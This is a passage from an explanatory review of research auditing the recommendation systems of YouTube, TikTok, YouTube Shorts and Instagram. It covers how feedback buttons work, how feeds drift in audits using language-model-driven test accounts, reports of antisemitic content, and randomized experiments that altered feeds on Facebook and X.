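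Clicking "Not interested" worked best, cutting the topic's share of the homepage by an average of 88%. The share fell from 42% to 2% for opposition to religion and from 28% to 10% for the political left. Watching neutral news cut the average share by 38%. In accounts where the page was only refreshed, the average share rose by 32%. Each combination of topic and action had only five accounts with ten recommendations each, so 2% is a single video, and a small difference between two actions is weak evidence that one works better.

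"Don't recommend channel" almost completely removed the channels that the accounts had rejected, but the homepage kept showing other channels on the same topic. These made up 16% to 24% of recommendations at the end, compared with at most 10% for "Not interested". A viewer who wants to avoid a topic, not just one channel, would do better with "Not interested".

None of the actions significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. Unlike Tomlein's team, Liu and colleagues opened the same video each time they checked, so this result is further evidence that the list depends mainly on which video is playing. Someone who rejects a topic and later opens a video about it will therefore probably see more of that topic recommended beside that video.

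The table compares the two experiments. It also gives the share of American adult YouTube users who knew each control existed, which Liu and colleagues estimated from a survey of 300 people.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's homepage share (Liu and colleagues) | Users who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
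| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% | 94% |

The experiments behind the 11% and 88% figures measured different things, so the results do not contradict each other. The test accounts sent up to 40 refusals about one topic within a few hours and never went back to watching it. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each over up to seven months, while they kept using YouTube. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside videos, where Liu's team found no significant effect.

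These differences help explain why the buttons worked so much better in Liu's test, but not why "Not interested" came last in one experiment and first in the other. A single click on it may be too vague for YouTube to act on, while 40 clicks on videos from several channels may be enough to identify what the videos have in common. Neither team tested this. Both experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, and YouTube may treat the buttons differently now.

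### Identical accounts on TikTok

A more recent test covers TikTok, where videos play automatically, so even the time before a swipe is a signal. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to copy an account's history so they could compare several reactions from the same starting point.

Researchers ran TikTok's Android app on simulated phones and recorded the messages the app sent to report what an account had watched. They then sent the same reports from new accounts, which gave those accounts the same viewing history without playing the videos. To check that this worked, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each, without reporting any views. The copies got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

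In the main experiment, each original account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. Videos on the account's topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking, 44.5% for betting and 38% for fitness. In the feeds of accounts that skipped every video, 8.5% of the videos were about cooking, 1.5% about betting and 1.5% about fitness.

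Kaplan and colleagues first tested refusals on copies of a TikTok cooking account, with two copies for each reaction. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it and 16% for those that skipped it within two seconds, a reduction of 47.5%. For copies that marked cooking videos "Not Interested", the share was 4.75%, which was 84.4% lower than for copies that kept watching and close to the share for an account with no history. These copies watched each cooking video before refusing it, so the recommender evidently gave the refusal more weight than the watch time.

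They then repeated the comparison five times for each of the three topics. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and the other 5 showed no clear difference.

In the last phase, half of the refusing accounts went back to watching their topic while their twins kept refusing it. Kaplan and colleagues called it a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

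| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Not Interested" seems to have given more protection, though perhaps partly because it left the account fewer videos on the topic to resume watching. Describing a topic's return as a "relapse" also assumes that the user really wanted to avoid it, but a cook who took a break from recipes would be pleased to see them return.

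Every account that stopped refusing the topic also started watching it again, so the experiment can't show whether a refusal wears off by itself. The European Commission's preliminary view is that the effect of TikTok's button does fade. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that real users are less persistent than the experiment's accounts, and that a statistically significant reduction may still be smaller than a user expects.

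### Controls that few people use

A button that works well in an experiment can still do little for most users if they don't know about it or can't find it. On TikTok, "Not Interested" appears only after a long press on the video or in the "Share" menu, which is an unintuitive place for it. Among YouTube users who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. But only 56% of users knew about it, so probably fewer than half of those with unwanted recommendations had ever tried it. The best-known control was the dislike button, which users rated as the least effective.

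Mozilla also surveyed more than 2,700 people for its project. Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* reports that many of them had resorted to trial and error, combining the official buttons with their own tactics.

Negative feedback is also rare in the data that platforms learn from. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examines a sample of 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Half of them watched more than 4,600 videos during the period studied, but only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on any video. When a user has watched thousands of videos without giving negative feedback, the recommender has to infer their preferences almost entirely from their viewing behavior.

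People send more feedback when the buttons are easier to reach. Mozilla's participants sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos when they had the extension's button and 37 when they didn't. A few very active people made that difference statistically uncertain, but it was clear when they were excluded, with rates of 50 and 23. In a live test described in *Shape Your Feed* (2026), feedback buttons that adapted to the content raised clicks by 3.3%, but the feed didn't improve significantly until the platform combined them with a system that acted on the answers.

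*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that reminds users of their preferences while they scroll. Users describe in words what they want to see more of or avoid. The extension hides videos that match what they want to avoid. To influence the recommender, it also searches for videos on topics they want and plays and likes them in the background. In a ten-day study, eight people used the full version, and seven used a version with the same settings but no reminders, which adjusted the recommender only when they created a preference or pressed a button.

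The eight participants who got reminders refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the seven who didn't made one refinement between them. Videos that users had asked for made up 49% of the feed with reminders and 20% without. One person in the group without reminders forgot that the extension existed. The groups did not differ significantly in unwanted videos, but both versions of the extension hid these automatically, so the study hardly tests whether reminders help people get rid of them. The study had 15 participants, recruited through personal contacts, so it is better evidence about why people neglect settings than about how well such a tool would work for the public.

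### What Twitter users said they wanted

A platform could also ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, estimated how this would change a feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each person they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see more like it.

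Overall, people liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the answers). For political tweets, they liked the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. If the answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, a difference of 0.18 would be like 14 in every 100 people switching from "yes" to "indifferent". That is modest, but Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for politics, people's stated preferences conflicted with their revealed ones.

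The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier, and more tweets that were hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents. The accounts a person follows can't fully explain these differences, since the comparison tweets came from accounts the same person followed. But Milli and colleagues note that years of recommendations may have influenced whom people followed.

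They then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side.

For example, suppose Twitter shows a conservative ten tweets. Three are by conservatives, and two of these attack liberals. Three are by liberals, and two of these attack conservatives. The other four are about gardening. If the reader says no to all the liberals' tweets and gets three more about gardening instead, the number of hostile tweets falls from four to two, but both attack liberals, and the reader no longer sees anything that liberals write.

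Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced hostility toward the reader's own side but hardly changed hostility toward the other side. They warn that such ranking could therefore strengthen people's existing views. Liu's team raises a similar concern about "Not interested", which users could click to remove political views they dislike.

The warning is tentative because the third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A platform could therefore follow users' stated preferences and use another standard to choose between tweets they want equally.

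### What a fair test would measure

Clicks and watch time can't be used to judge these controls, because the recommender may have inferred the wrong preferences from them. But what people say they want can also be misleading. They may ask for documentaries because they would like to be the kind of person who watches them, or refuse a video because they saw it yesterday. *Shape Your Feed* notes that some dismissals and dislikes are unintentional.

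Barua and colleagues therefore distinguish stated preferences from reflective ones, which people form by considering their goals and how they want to spend their time. People can't always give their reflective preferences when asked. In Kaplan's experiment, an account that goes back to watching betting videos could represent someone whose interests have changed or someone who is trying to stop gambling, and both would have the same viewing history. Asking users what they want might distinguish the two, but the person trying to stop could give one answer during a match and another the next morning.

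A fair test would measure how far a recommender reduces content that users have specifically refused and still do not want after time to reflect. Researchers would ask people what they want to see less of, and whether they mean a video, a channel or a whole topic. They would check the answers against examples and ask again some weeks later. As in Mozilla's experiment, they would withhold a random group's refusals from the platform. They would then measure the exposure share of the refused content in both groups, separately for the homepage and the list beside a video. They would also measure how much wanted content had disappeared, since a recommender could remove betting videos by removing all sports videos.

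If a user later clicked on content they had refused, the refusal would still count unless they said they were withdrawing it. Researchers should report results for users who withdraw a refusal separately instead of excluding them. If a recommender kept showing people betting videos until they withdrew their objection, excluding them would hide the failure that the test was meant to find.

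## Drift in short-video feeds

Most of the methods described so far rely on pages that show several recommendations at once. A crawler can copy the list beside a YouTube video, and a test account can open one item and ignore the rest. TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram's Reels instead play one video at a time, and the viewer has to swipe to see what comes next.

A test account also can't view a short-video feed without reacting to it. On an ordinary YouTube page, it can record 20 recommendations without clicking any of them. In a short-video feed, it has to watch or swipe past each video to see the next, and the app records how long each one played. The app takes watching to the end as a sign of interest and swiping at once as a lack of it, even if the account does the same for every video. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance how the account will respond to videos they haven't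 seen, and that decision changes the feed they are trying to measure.

### Accounts run by a language model

Some earlier audits of TikTok used fixed rules, such as liking every video with a certain hashtag. But hashtags are a poor guide to a video's viewpoint. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) found in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* that "#trump" was among the six hashtags that Democratic-aligned channels used most.

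Pecher and colleagues, at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava, had a language model decide what to watch instead. They ran 68 accounts that posed as Americans aged 18 to 24. Each account had an interest in one of four divisive topics (the flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics), and most accounts took one side of it. Cooking served as a neutral topic for comparison. A typical account worked like this:

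1. It searched TikTok for phrases such as "NASA lies flat earth truth" until it had watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its topic and side.
2. It waited a day, to give the recommender time to respond.
3. It then spent about an hour a day on the "For You" feed for 15 days. Software turned each video's sound into text and passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, along with the description and any on-screen text.
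4. If GPT-4.1 judged that the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it skipped the video after a second or two, about as long as a person would take to decide.

Automated accounts break TikTok's terms of service, but Pecher and colleagues argue that the EU's Digital Services Act permits them for research into systemic risks.

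On 350 videos the team had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90% of the time. The team found those videos by searching, so they may have been clearer than videos in a real feed. GPT-4.1 also labelled the results, because the accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos, too many to check by hand. When it wrongly labelled a video as a match, the account watched a video it should have skipped, and the researchers counted that video as a match.

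The team measured three kinds of drift. "Preference-aligned" drift measures repetition, as a change in the share of the feed that matches the account's interests, including cooking. "Polarisation-topic" drift is a change in the balance between the divisive topic and cooking. "Polarisation-stance" drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of the divisive topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. None of them measures escalation, because a complaint about the cost of climate policy and a claim that global warming is a hoax both count as "oppose".

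### Politics stayed and climate change vanished

In September 2025, 32 accounts each started by watching 25 cooking videos and then 25 videos on a divisive topic. Videos on either topic soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. After three days, the accounts watched another 25 videos on the same divisive topic, which made almost no difference to their feeds.

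Another 32 accounts, eight for each divisive topic, searched only for their topic but still watched any cooking videos the feed offered. The table shows how many videos on the topic each group of eight saw, next to the total uses of the topic's ten most common hashtags.

| Topic | Videos on the topic | Hashtag uses |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 31.1 million |
| Flat earth | 735 | 0.6 million |
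| Vaccines | 126 | 22.3 million |
| Climate change | 6 | 1.2 million |

In the politics group, matching videos rose to between 60% and 80% of the feed after the first day. Cooking settled at about a quarter, and the balance between the two then held steady. Matching videos fell to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days before recovering. Pecher and colleagues interpret these dips as TikTok trying out other material.

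Flat-earth videos became more common at first, but cooking overtook them after five days. The vaccine and climate accounts initially saw mostly unrelated videos, then more and more cooking. In the tests, GPT-4.1's only topic errors were wrongly flagging videos as on-topic, so missed videos probably don't explain the low counts. An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for all four topics (3,010, 472, 121 and 3) without explaining the difference, but the topics rank in the same order.

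Popularity alone can't explain these results. Vaccine hashtags were nearly as common as political ones, yet the politics accounts saw about 40 times as many videos on their topic. Flat-earth hashtags were the rarest, but flat-earth videos still outnumbered vaccine videos in the feeds by almost six to one. However, hashtag totals build up over years, and many of the vaccine videos may date from the pandemic. If so, TikTok had fewer new ones to recommend in 2025 than the total suggests.

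TikTok may also handle some topics differently. When the researchers tested search phrases about climate change, TikTok often showed a notice that the topic was unavailable. A similar restriction on recommendations would explain why eight accounts were shown only six climate videos in 15 days, but the audit data don't show whether one exists.

The two sets of politics accounts also show how much early viewing matters. Both sets watched political and cooking videos whenever they appeared. Cooking took over in the accounts that had started with it, while politics stayed dominant in those that had searched only for politics. In Le Merrer's model of a recommender with a memory, the initial mix of videos similarly affects which type takes over. These results therefore don't show that TikTok promotes politics whatever the user does.

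### Which side the videos took

Accounts that had taken one side in US politics mostly kept getting videos from that side, with a few from the other. The balance didn't drift in either direction, and the two sides got similar numbers of videos.

Results for the other topics were less even, so TikTok evidently did not treat all false claims alike. Accounts that had watched flat-earth believers got many more videos on the subject, mostly from other believers, while accounts that had watched people debunk the theory saw only about eight flat-earth videos of any kind. With vaccines, by contrast, the accounts seeded with misinformation saw only about two videos on the topic on average.

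In January 2026, the team showed four more accounts 50 political videos each, 25 from each side, and then ran the accounts for nine days. Their stance balance, where negative numbers mean left-leaning, moved from about −0.7 to about −0.8. This means the left-leaning share of their political videos rose from about 85% to 90%. Most of that imbalance was there from the start, so the skew is more striking than the small drift.

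Pecher and colleagues suggest that the skew may reflect events in the United States at the time. It may also depend on how they defined the sides. Their search phrases were all about Donald Trump, so "left" largely meant "critical of Trump". GPT-4.1 had to assign every political video to one side or the other, even a neutral news report.

The researchers list several other limits. All the accounts were new and appeared to be in the United States, and TikTok may treat new accounts differently from old ones. Cooking was the only neutral topic, and it is unusually popular, with about 178 million hashtag uses. The accounts also watched, liked and bookmarked every matching video, a much stronger signal than most people send.

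### The 2024 election on TikTok

Audits of TikTok around the 2024 US election found a skew in the opposite direction. Ibrahim's team opened 21 new accounts a week from the end of April to early November 2024, using software that made them appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts played up to 400 videos that favoured one party on their first day. Three accounts a week skipped this stage as controls. For the next six days, each account played its "For You" feed ten videos at a time, with an hour's break after each batch to avoid TikTok's bot detection.

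*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) analyzes the 323 of 567 runs that were complete enough to use. Three language models voted on whether each video was political and which party it helped. According to PsyPost, the Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the skew.

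Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether TikTok recommended more Republican videos simply because they were more popular. They simulated feeds that picked videos by likes, views, comments and similar figures, and none was as skewed as the real feed. They also calculated that a hidden measure of engagement could explain the skew only if the gap between the parties on it was 98 times the gap in likes.

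This makes popularity a weaker explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone at TikTok deliberately favoured Republicans. Likes may be a poor guide to how long people watch, since an attack on a politician could hold viewers' attention without earning many likes. The language models also relied on transcripts, which were available for only 23% of the distinct videos recommended, but the researchers found a similar partisan mix in a sample of videos without them.

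The feeds of new partisan accounts were more one-sided in autumn than in spring. Each account lasted only a week, so this difference does not show drift within any one feed. During that week, political content rose sharply after the first day, then gradually declined but stayed well above the level in the control accounts. One likely reason for the decline is that the accounts watched whatever came up once their training was over, so they no longer showed a preference for politics. The Kempelen accounts kept showing a preference by skipping everything that didn't match it.

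Pecher and colleagues also cite an audit by Shin and Jitkajornwanich (2024), which found that TikTok drifted toward far-right content even for users who hadn't looked for it. All these results are from 2024 or earlier. Ibrahim's team had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok stepped up its bot detection in November and the accounts stopped working.

### From politics to entertainment on YouTube Shorts

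Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, found that recommendations drifted away from politics altogether. They started from 4,542 Shorts about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, the territorial dispute in the South China Sea or a general mix of subjects. For each, they opened a browser with no viewing history and scrolled through the next 50 recommendations. They did this three times, watching each video for 3 seconds in one run, 15 seconds in another and up to a minute in the third, and collected 685,842 videos in total.

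The starting videos about Taiwan and the South China Sea were mostly political. The next recommendation was usually unrelated to them, however long the browser had played them. From then on, most videos were entertainment, with a more cheerful tone and far more views. When the browser played videos for up to a minute, the mix fluctuated more after the tenth video, partly because advertisements appeared.

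Cakmak and colleagues see signs of a bias against political content. But YouTube had very little information about a browser used to watch only one video, and may instead have shown what was popular with everyone. They also cite a fall in the political share of the general mix, from about 10% to almost zero. However, they built that mix by searching for 15 categories, including "News & Politics", so the 10% reflects their own search terms.

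The study still suggests that the default feed doesn't lead a newcomer who opens one political Short to more politics, let alone to anything extreme. It can't show what would happen to a viewer who had watched 25 political Shorts.

### How easily a feed can be driven to a topic

Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, approached the problem from the other end and asked how a user could fill a feed with a chosen kind of video. They designed software that learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking, skipping or reposting, bring the feed closest to a target. It scores each video from 0 to 1 on topic and again on negative sentiment, then calculates a reward:

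reward = 1 − distance from the target / √2

The greatest possible distance is √2. Suppose the target is (1, 1), a video entirely about eating disorders and entirely negative. A video that scores 0.6 on topic and 0.8 on sentiment is √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.45 away, so its reward is 1 − 0.45/√2 = 0.68. A regulator could use software that had learned the most efficient route to count how many actions separate a new user from harmful content, much as researchers once counted clicks on a recommendation graph.

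On TikTok, the team used a fixed rule instead of this learning version, liking any video that a classifier judged to be on target and skipping the rest. The learning version would have needed thousands of videos for each topic, and 1,000 videos take at least eight hours, if TikTok's bot detection allows that many.

After about 100 videos, an account that liked videos about pets had received three times as many of them as a control account that only scrolled, and one that liked sports videos had received twice as many. An account that liked sad videos on any subject received no more of them than the control. But an account that liked sad videos about mental health had received twice as many as the control after 125 videos, and about three times as many by the end. Some of these were about depression, bereavement and self-harm.

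Each experiment used only one account, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok responds more to a video's topic than to its mood. If so, it might have difficulty distinguishing a user who wants support in recovering from anorexia from one who wants encouragement to continue. Distances between embeddings have the same problem. The team's own classifier also mislabelled many videos about eating disorders as being about mental health in general.

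In 2024, researchers at Dublin City University set up accounts posing as teenage boys on ten phones, five using TikTok and five using YouTube Shorts. Within 23 minutes, every account had been shown anti-feminist or other extreme videos, including accounts that had not looked for them. This suggests that such videos could reach boys with ordinary interests. The videos became much more common once the accounts watched them, and by the end they made up about three quarters of recommendations. Because both feeds responded so strongly to viewing, that share would be a poor estimate of what a boy who swiped past the videos would see.

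### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the accounts behaved. The Shorts browsers had watched one political video, and the topic disappeared from their feeds immediately. Ibrahim's accounts watched hundreds on the first day and then stopped choosing them, and politics gradually became less common in their feeds. The Kempelen politics accounts kept choosing political videos and kept getting them. These results suggest that a feed stays on a topic as long as the user keeps responding to it, although the vaccine and climate accounts are clear exceptions.

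The timing of the audits probably matters too. Ibrahim's audit found a surplus of attacks on Democrats while a Democrat was president, and the Kempelen team found a surplus of videos critical of Trump while he was president. Both results could be explained by criticism of whoever is in power doing well on TikTok, or by a change to TikTok's recommender between the audits. Neither team tested these explanations. Pecher and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Mosnar and others, some of them from the same team, which reported that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

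There is less evidence about differences between countries. Ibrahim's team found the Republican skew in all three states, so location within the United States seems to have mattered little. The YouTube audit in Kyrgyzstan showed that feeds elsewhere depend on what people make in the local language. The Shorts study used English search terms for Taiwan's election, so it may not describe what Taiwanese voters saw. Pecher and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply outside the United States.

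### Antisemitic videos on Instagram

In 2026, campaign groups and a journalist ran much smaller tests on Instagram and reported much more alarming results. The most detailed report, *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026), came from the Combat Antisemitism Movement. Researchers used two new accounts, one following wellness creators and the other fitness creators, for three 45-minute sessions each in May. They engaged only with mainstream posts and sorted the others into four levels, from distrust of institutions (level 1) to coded (level 3) and explicit antisemitism (level 4).

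Levels 3 and 4 made up 32% of the wellness account's 59 "classifiable" videos and 24% of the fitness account's 71. On the third day, the wellness account received nine explicitly antisemitic videos, including translated speeches by Hitler. Marks puts these nine at 31% of that day's total.

That 31% is probably not the share of all the videos the account was shown. It represents nine of about 29 videos, which is very few for 45 minutes of scrolling. The researchers recorded no videos for the fitness account on its first day, which suggests that they left out ordinary fitness posts. If the wellness account was shown a new video every 20 seconds, it would have been shown 135 in the session, and nine would be about 7%. That would still be a disturbing amount for someone who follows wellness creators.

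The levels are also broad. Level 3 includes claims that COVID was a hoax and that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, whether or not the video mentions Jews. Marks did publish links to the videos, so others can check the labels.

The larger problem is the lack of a control account. Marks argues that Instagram led both users from self-improvement to antisemitism. But the wellness account got a coded video in its first session, before it had much history, and the two accounts sometimes received the same videos. Both facts would also be expected if Instagram showed popular conspiracy videos to many new users by default. An account that followed gardeners could have helped separate these explanations. The researchers may also have influenced the feeds by saving links, because this takes time and Instagram may have counted that time as interest.

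An earlier test by the same organisation is even harder to interpret. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Instagram’s Algorithm Feeds Antisemitic Content to Millions, New CAM Research Finds* reports that Instagram recommended 100 antisemitic posts in 96 hours, but that count means little without the number of other posts that appeared.

The Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026) describes tests in November that began with searches about Jewish life. Researchers opened a new account, searched for "synagogue" and watched some of the suggested videos. The first was an AI-generated video of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. In less than an hour, almost the whole feed was antisemitic. Harrison Dupré's *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (2026) adds that the researchers had spent that time watching a series of antisemitic videos.

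Harrison Dupré then repeated the test for *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026). Searches for words such as "rabbi" and "Judaism" returned a mix of travel videos, celebrations of Jewish culture and hateful memes. Harrison Dupré opened some of the hateful posts and looked through the accounts that posted them, but did not like or follow anything. Antisemitic videos appeared on the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Racial pseudoscience and attacks on Muslims appeared later.

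These tests are good evidence that Instagram recommends such videos and that a user who shows a little curiosity can quickly get a feed full of them. One account isn't enough to show how often this happens, or whether a user who ignored the hateful search results would have had the same feed. The November tests mostly found repetition, since the accounts opened antisemitic posts and got more of them. The spread to other kinds of hatred is closer to escalation, but nobody scored the videos for extremity over time.

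Meta, which owns Instagram, told Harrison Dupré that creating an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". This is a fair objection to using these tests to estimate what most people see. It is a weaker response to the finding that a neutral search led to hateful videos in the first place, and it hardly applies to Marks's accounts, which followed ordinary wellness and fitness creators.

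The Nexus Project blames Meta's loosening of its hate speech moderation in January 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that the company disputes this. The tests can't show whether the policy change was responsible, because nobody ran the same searches on new accounts before it. Jewish Insider (2026) reports that Instagram removed only 19 of 253 accounts and posts that the Anti-Defamation League had flagged for extremism and hate, but this tests Instagram's moderation rather than its recommendations.

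Meta also told Harrison Dupré that hateful violations had stayed at a consistent level across its platforms since 2025. An average like this can hide a serious problem for a small group. If one user in 10,000 had a feed that was half antisemitic, those videos would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall share. Meta's figure also includes only posts that break its rules. When the Nexus Project reported antisemitic videos, Instagram replied that the videos didn't break them.

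## Experiments on whether altered feeds change people

A feed full of antisemitic videos might persuade the person watching, disgust them or bore them. Test accounts can't show which happens, because they have no opinions to change. Browsing panels record real people, but they can't show whether hostile videos led to hostile views or the other way round. Questioning panel members before and after an election campaign doesn't solve the problem, because the campaign may have changed their views.

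Random assignment lets researchers separate the effect of a feed from differences between the people who use it. They randomly choose half of the volunteers to receive a different feed. Both halves start with similar opinions and live through the same events, so if their answers later differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the feed. Researchers usually count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who ignored the instructions, because those who keep using an unfamiliar feed may differ from those who give up on it.

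To test a recommender, researchers have to change which videos it offers and let people choose what to watch. If they instead make people watch a particular video, they learn how well it persuades people who have no choice, but the people it would persuade may never click on it when a recommender offers it.

### How researchers altered the feeds

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and 11 colleagues built a copy of YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a starting video, then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. A "slanted" recommender offered three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the other side, while a "balanced" recommender offered two of each. Liberals and conservatives started with a video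 from their own side, and moderates with one from either. Three of the four experiments used this design to test the effect of repeatedly recommending mostly same-side videos. The fourth tested escalation by playing a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level.

Meta worked with outside academics to alter the real feeds of consenting American users around the 2020 election. In one trial, Facebook and Instagram replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in which Facebook moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The academics had the final say over the analysis, but *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the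 project's outside observer as saying that Meta "set the agenda". These trials are now dated, since they tested feeds from six years ago.

Researchers can also alter a feed without the platform's help by changing it in the user's browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with a browser extension in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that contained at least four. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, and each group had its own controls. Science published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

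In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to stay on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

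The longest trial is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which compared five alternative rankings with users' ordinary feeds on three platforms at once.

| What changed | Year | Users | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on a copy of YouTube | 2021–2024 | 8,883 | about 23 minutes |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds made chronological | 2020 | more than 20,000 on each | three months |
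| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | 2020 | 23,377 | three months |
| Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 2024 | 1,256 | one week |
| X's algorithm switched on or off | 2023 | 4,965 | seven weeks |
| Five new rankings on three platforms | 2024 | 9,386 | six months |

### What people saw

The trials consistently show that ranking has a large effect on what people see, but not that an unranked feed is healthier. According to Iyer, the chronological feed on Facebook cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It also slightly reduced the share of content from people's own political side (from 53.7% to 48.1%) and from the other side (from 20.7% to 18.7%).

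When Facebook ranked like-minded sources lower in people's feeds, their share of what people saw fell to 36.2%. Nyhan and colleagues found that most of the replacement content came from sources on neither side, so people saw only modestly more from the opposing side.

On X, the ranked feed contained far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11.3% against 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%). Gauthier and colleagues classed 17.1% of posts in the ranked feed as conservative, compared with 14.6% in the chronological feed. The liberal share was only slightly higher in the ranked feed (33% against 32%). These figures are evidence that the ranked feed favours conservativeposts, but not that it shows users increasingly extreme content.

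The browser extension changed the feed most precisely. Piccardi and colleagues used it to reduce exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one group and increase it by 23% in the other.

Naijia Liu's team also looked for escalation in the real YouTube recommendations they had collected. Judging by the transcripts, the recommended videos were slightly milder than the extreme videos they appeared beside, so the team had to put together the escalating series by hand.

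### What people chose next

People partly follow what a recommender offers. On the copy of YouTube, slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos in liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it in conservatives' choices by 12. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, which matches the conservatives' shift and is twice the liberals'. With either recommender, people also picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than expected by chance.

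The slant affected how long some people watched, but not in a consistent direction. In one minimum-wage experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the recommendations were slanted. In the gun-control experiment, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less.

People used real platforms less when the feed was chronological. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023), Dean Eckles, who worked for Facebook until 2017, compared the Meta results with predictions he had published before they came out. He had guessed that time on Facebook would fall by 8%, but it fell by 21%. On X, switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching it off lowered the index by 0.06, which could be chance.

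Removing one kind of post seems to reduce engagement much less than switching to a chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though with a few hundred people in each group they could have missed a moderate one. According to its title, the six-month trial reduced polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". These results are compatible with the 21% fall on Facebook, because flagged posts made up only about a tenth of the feeds on X, whereas a chronological feed reorders everything.

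In the trial that moved like-minded sources down in the feed, people engaged with those sources less in total because they saw fewer of their posts. But they became more likely to engage with each post they did see, so showing people less of something doesn't necessarily make them want it less.

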